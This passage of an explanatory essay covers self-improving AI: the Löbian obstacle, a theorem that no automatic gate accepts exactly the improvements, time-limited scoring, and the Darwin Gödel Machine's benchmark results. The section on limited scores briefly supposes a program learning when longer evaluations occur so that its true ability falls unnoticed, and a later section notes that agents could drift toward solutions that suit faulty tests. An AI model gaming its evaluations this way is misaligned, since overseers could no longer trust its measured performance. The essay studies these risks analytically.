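This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The robot can't establish the successor's safety by this route, though the successor may still be safe. *Tiling Agents* describes the wider problem, in which an agent creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, and the original needs to know that they will all keep similar goals. The obstacle also seems to affect Schmidhuber's example of a faster searcher. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they support are good, and to be sure of that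 in general, the machine would have to trust its own axioms.

A robot can get around the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Suppose system 0 is ordinary arithmetic, system 1 adds the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true, and so on. A robot that uses system 5 can trust a successor that uses system 4, which can trust one that uses system 3. After five replacements, the robot uses system 0 and can't trust even an exact copy of itself. Each version has to accept fewer proofs than the one before, which is strange for a process meant to be self-improvement.

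Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named the obstacle in 2013, also found ways to avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions. Each is an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power. But Fallenstein and Soares showed that an agent that can trust its successors can also keep leaving an important task to its future versions and never do it.

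*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the new robot look for proofs while the old one still decides what to press. A program that modifies itself might then have to leave some parts of its code unchanged. The Gödel machine, by contrast, is allowed to rewrite all its software.

Others have changed the logic. Löb's argument relies on three assumptions about proof. One is that if the system has proved something, it can prove that it has. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions and become inconsistent when agents can form sentences like S. It presents two logics that avoid this and are still meant to describe human-like knowledge and belief. Any such logic has to drop at least one of the assumptions or restrict self-reference, so the agent loses some forms of reasoning that seem harmless.

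An agent can also accept less than proof. If it thinks a successor's proofs are right 99.9 per cent of the time, it can include the remaining risk in its expected utility. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

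That would still leave the harder case, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as building a successor that is more intelligent than its maker but still trustworthy and helpful. The paper adds that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. Such an agent can't state exactly what it would have to prove about its successor.

### No automatic test accepts exactly the improvements

Moser and colleagues ask whether any automatic procedure could recognise improvements, by proof or otherwise. They define a *gate* as a program that receives an old program p and a proposed replacement q, always stops, and either accepts or rejects q. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only strict improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both, although a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

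Its example uses the simple score from the start of this section. Let p be a program that prints 0, so its score is 0. Then build a q that runs the gate on p and q, and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

| Gate's decision on q | What q prints | Score of q | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | Accepts a change that improves nothing |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | Rejects an improvement |

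A result by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. The argument is similar to the one in which a program makes a predictor fail by outputting the opposite of each digit the predictor predicts.

The theorem is close to the much older *Rice's theorem*, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. Once we fix p, being an improvement on p is such a property. The new proof adds a specific q that makes the gate fail by using the gate itself, much as a student who knows the marking scheme can write an essay that scores well without being good.

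The result covers any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. The Legg-Hutter measure is such a score because it scores policies, so no gate can accept all and only the changes that raise an agent's Legg-Hutter score. The theorem doesn't directly cover scores that count running time, since two programs that compute the same thing can then score differently.

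Moser and colleagues show that a searching program also fails at the easier task of returning one improvement from a list of proposals if the list contains any, even when it can read the code that generates the list. In their counterexample, the first proposal prints 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it has picked a program that improves nothing, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

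Letting the gate toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either. Another program could simulate every possible sequence of tosses, calculate how likely the gate is to accept, and choose the more likely decision. That program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an opponent to construct q, but the gate would still be wrong about q if it came up. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because that gate is no longer just a program, but the person can also be wrong.

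A forum post, *Can we create a function that provably predicts the optimization power*, gives an informal version of the argument in which the environment defeats the test. You build a machine to remove red balls from a box and use a measure of optimisation power to bet on whether it will remove more than five. A being called Mu, which has a copy of your measure, destroys any machine that the measure rates highly and does the work for any that it rates poorly, so you always lose the bet.

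One commenter replies that if the measure is an average over many environments, a single hostile one doesn't make it unreliable. Another points out that Rice's theorem leaves special cases open. Both replies are right, and the second also applies to the theorem about gates. Moser and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted kinds of program. Schmidhuber had already made the similar point that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime deals with only a limited number of events.

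A gate can stay sound by accepting only changes that come with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, but it will then miss infinitely many improvements. A program could list every change the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the true improvements. One reason is that p might score 0 because it runs forever, and no matter how long we watch it, we can't be sure it won't print a 1 later. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a program could add them to the gate's list and so produce a complete list, which is impossible.

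### Guarantees for a limited score

Real tests have time limits. Moser and colleagues show that a searcher can be reliable if it considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a fixed number of steps. It then returns a proposal with a higher time-limited score whenever it considers one. The earlier trick no longer works, because a proposal that ran the whole searcher inside itself would exceed its time limit and score 0.

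The guarantee also holds for agents that interact with an environment, if there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, the agent has a time limit for each action, and the environment's probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. But an exact calculation can be impractical, because with ten possible observations at each of 100 steps, it may have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ histories.

The guarantee also applies only to the time-limited score. In Moser and colleagues' chain of programs, mentioned earlier, each change raises this score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, the first version solves all of them correctly, but too slowly to count. Each change makes one task fast and gives up on another:

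| Changes accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks failed | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate works perfectly here, and none of the programs is designed to fool it. A gate that is complete for the time-limited score must still accept all five changes, even though the last version can solve only half of what the first could.

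Whether this is a decline depends on the purpose. If late answers are worthless, as they were for the mail-sorting machine, the time-limited score is what matters and the series is an improvement. If the examiner imposed the limit only to save computing time, the program has lost half its ability. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the program learned when the longer evaluations happened.

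### Testing changes instead of proving them

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM). They argue that proving a change will help is impossible in practice. For instance, an extra tool might seem certain to help a language model but may confuse it. The DGM starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite its own harness, but the model never changes.

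In each of 80 rounds, the DGM does the following:

1. It picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code.
3. The DGM gives the new agent ten coding tasks, then more if it does well. In the main experiment, the most promising agents attempted 200.
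4. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that require fixing problems in real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model throughout. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the DGM raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The changes included editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Making several attempts requires more computation, so some of the gain might disappear if the scores were adjusted for it.

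Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions that lacked one part of the design. The Polyglot scores here are for a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14 per cent:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

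The second row comes closest to testing whether the agents got better at improving agents. The original agent could also produce much better agents, but the modified agents produced even better ones. In the full DGM, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent wrote the changes. These results are some evidence that the agents got better at making improvements. However, the DGM can't change its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself.

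The other two versions show why requiring every change to be an improvement can be a mistake. Two of the agents on the path to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a gate that accepted only strict improvements would have rejected both. An agent may be worth keeping for what its descendants can do, and a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, builds on this idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as guiding its search with a measure for whole family lines of agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that other successors, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

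Testing the agents under other conditions gave mixed results:

| Agent and test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Developed on Polyglot, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
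| Developed on Polyglot, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent developed on SWE-bench did much better with other models and on another benchmark, so its gains don't depend on one set of tasks. The agent developed on Polyglot gained little in the last three rows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of general skill, but this is more convincing for the SWE-bench agent.

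The DGM still relies on human-made benchmarks. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, by a different Zhang and colleagues, describes this as typical of current self-improving systems. Without outside feedback, language models are poor at correcting their own reasoning and often do worse after revising an answer. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which the paper also describes, develops its evaluators along with its agents. This may reduce dependence on fixed benchmarks, but it makes evaluator drift a more serious concern.

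### When the test is wrong

Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked it to make sure that every task was solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had released this version, stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI also examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about one in six of all tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

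This doesn't invalidate the DGM's gains. The first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests, so a faulty test that rejects every correct solution can't explain why the last agent did better. Such tests are more likely to hide a real improvement than to produce a false one. But some faulty tests may accept one correct solution and reject another. Over 80 rounds, the DGM could then favour agents whose solutions happen to suit the tests.

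Contamination makes the size of the gains harder to interpret. Both agents could draw on any solutions the model had memorised, but the one with better editing tools might have used them better. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent therefore shows that the agent got better at these tasks, but not how much better it would be at new ones. The best evidence that it learned something more general is its result on Polyglot, a benchmark it never used during development and that Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider less likely to have been in the model's training data.

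OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI has since examined that benchmark for similar problems. If researchers moved a system like the DGM to a new benchmark, they would have to retest the whole archive, not just the best agent. An agent with a low score might have written correct solutions that the old tests rejected, and the DGM would have been less likely to build on it.
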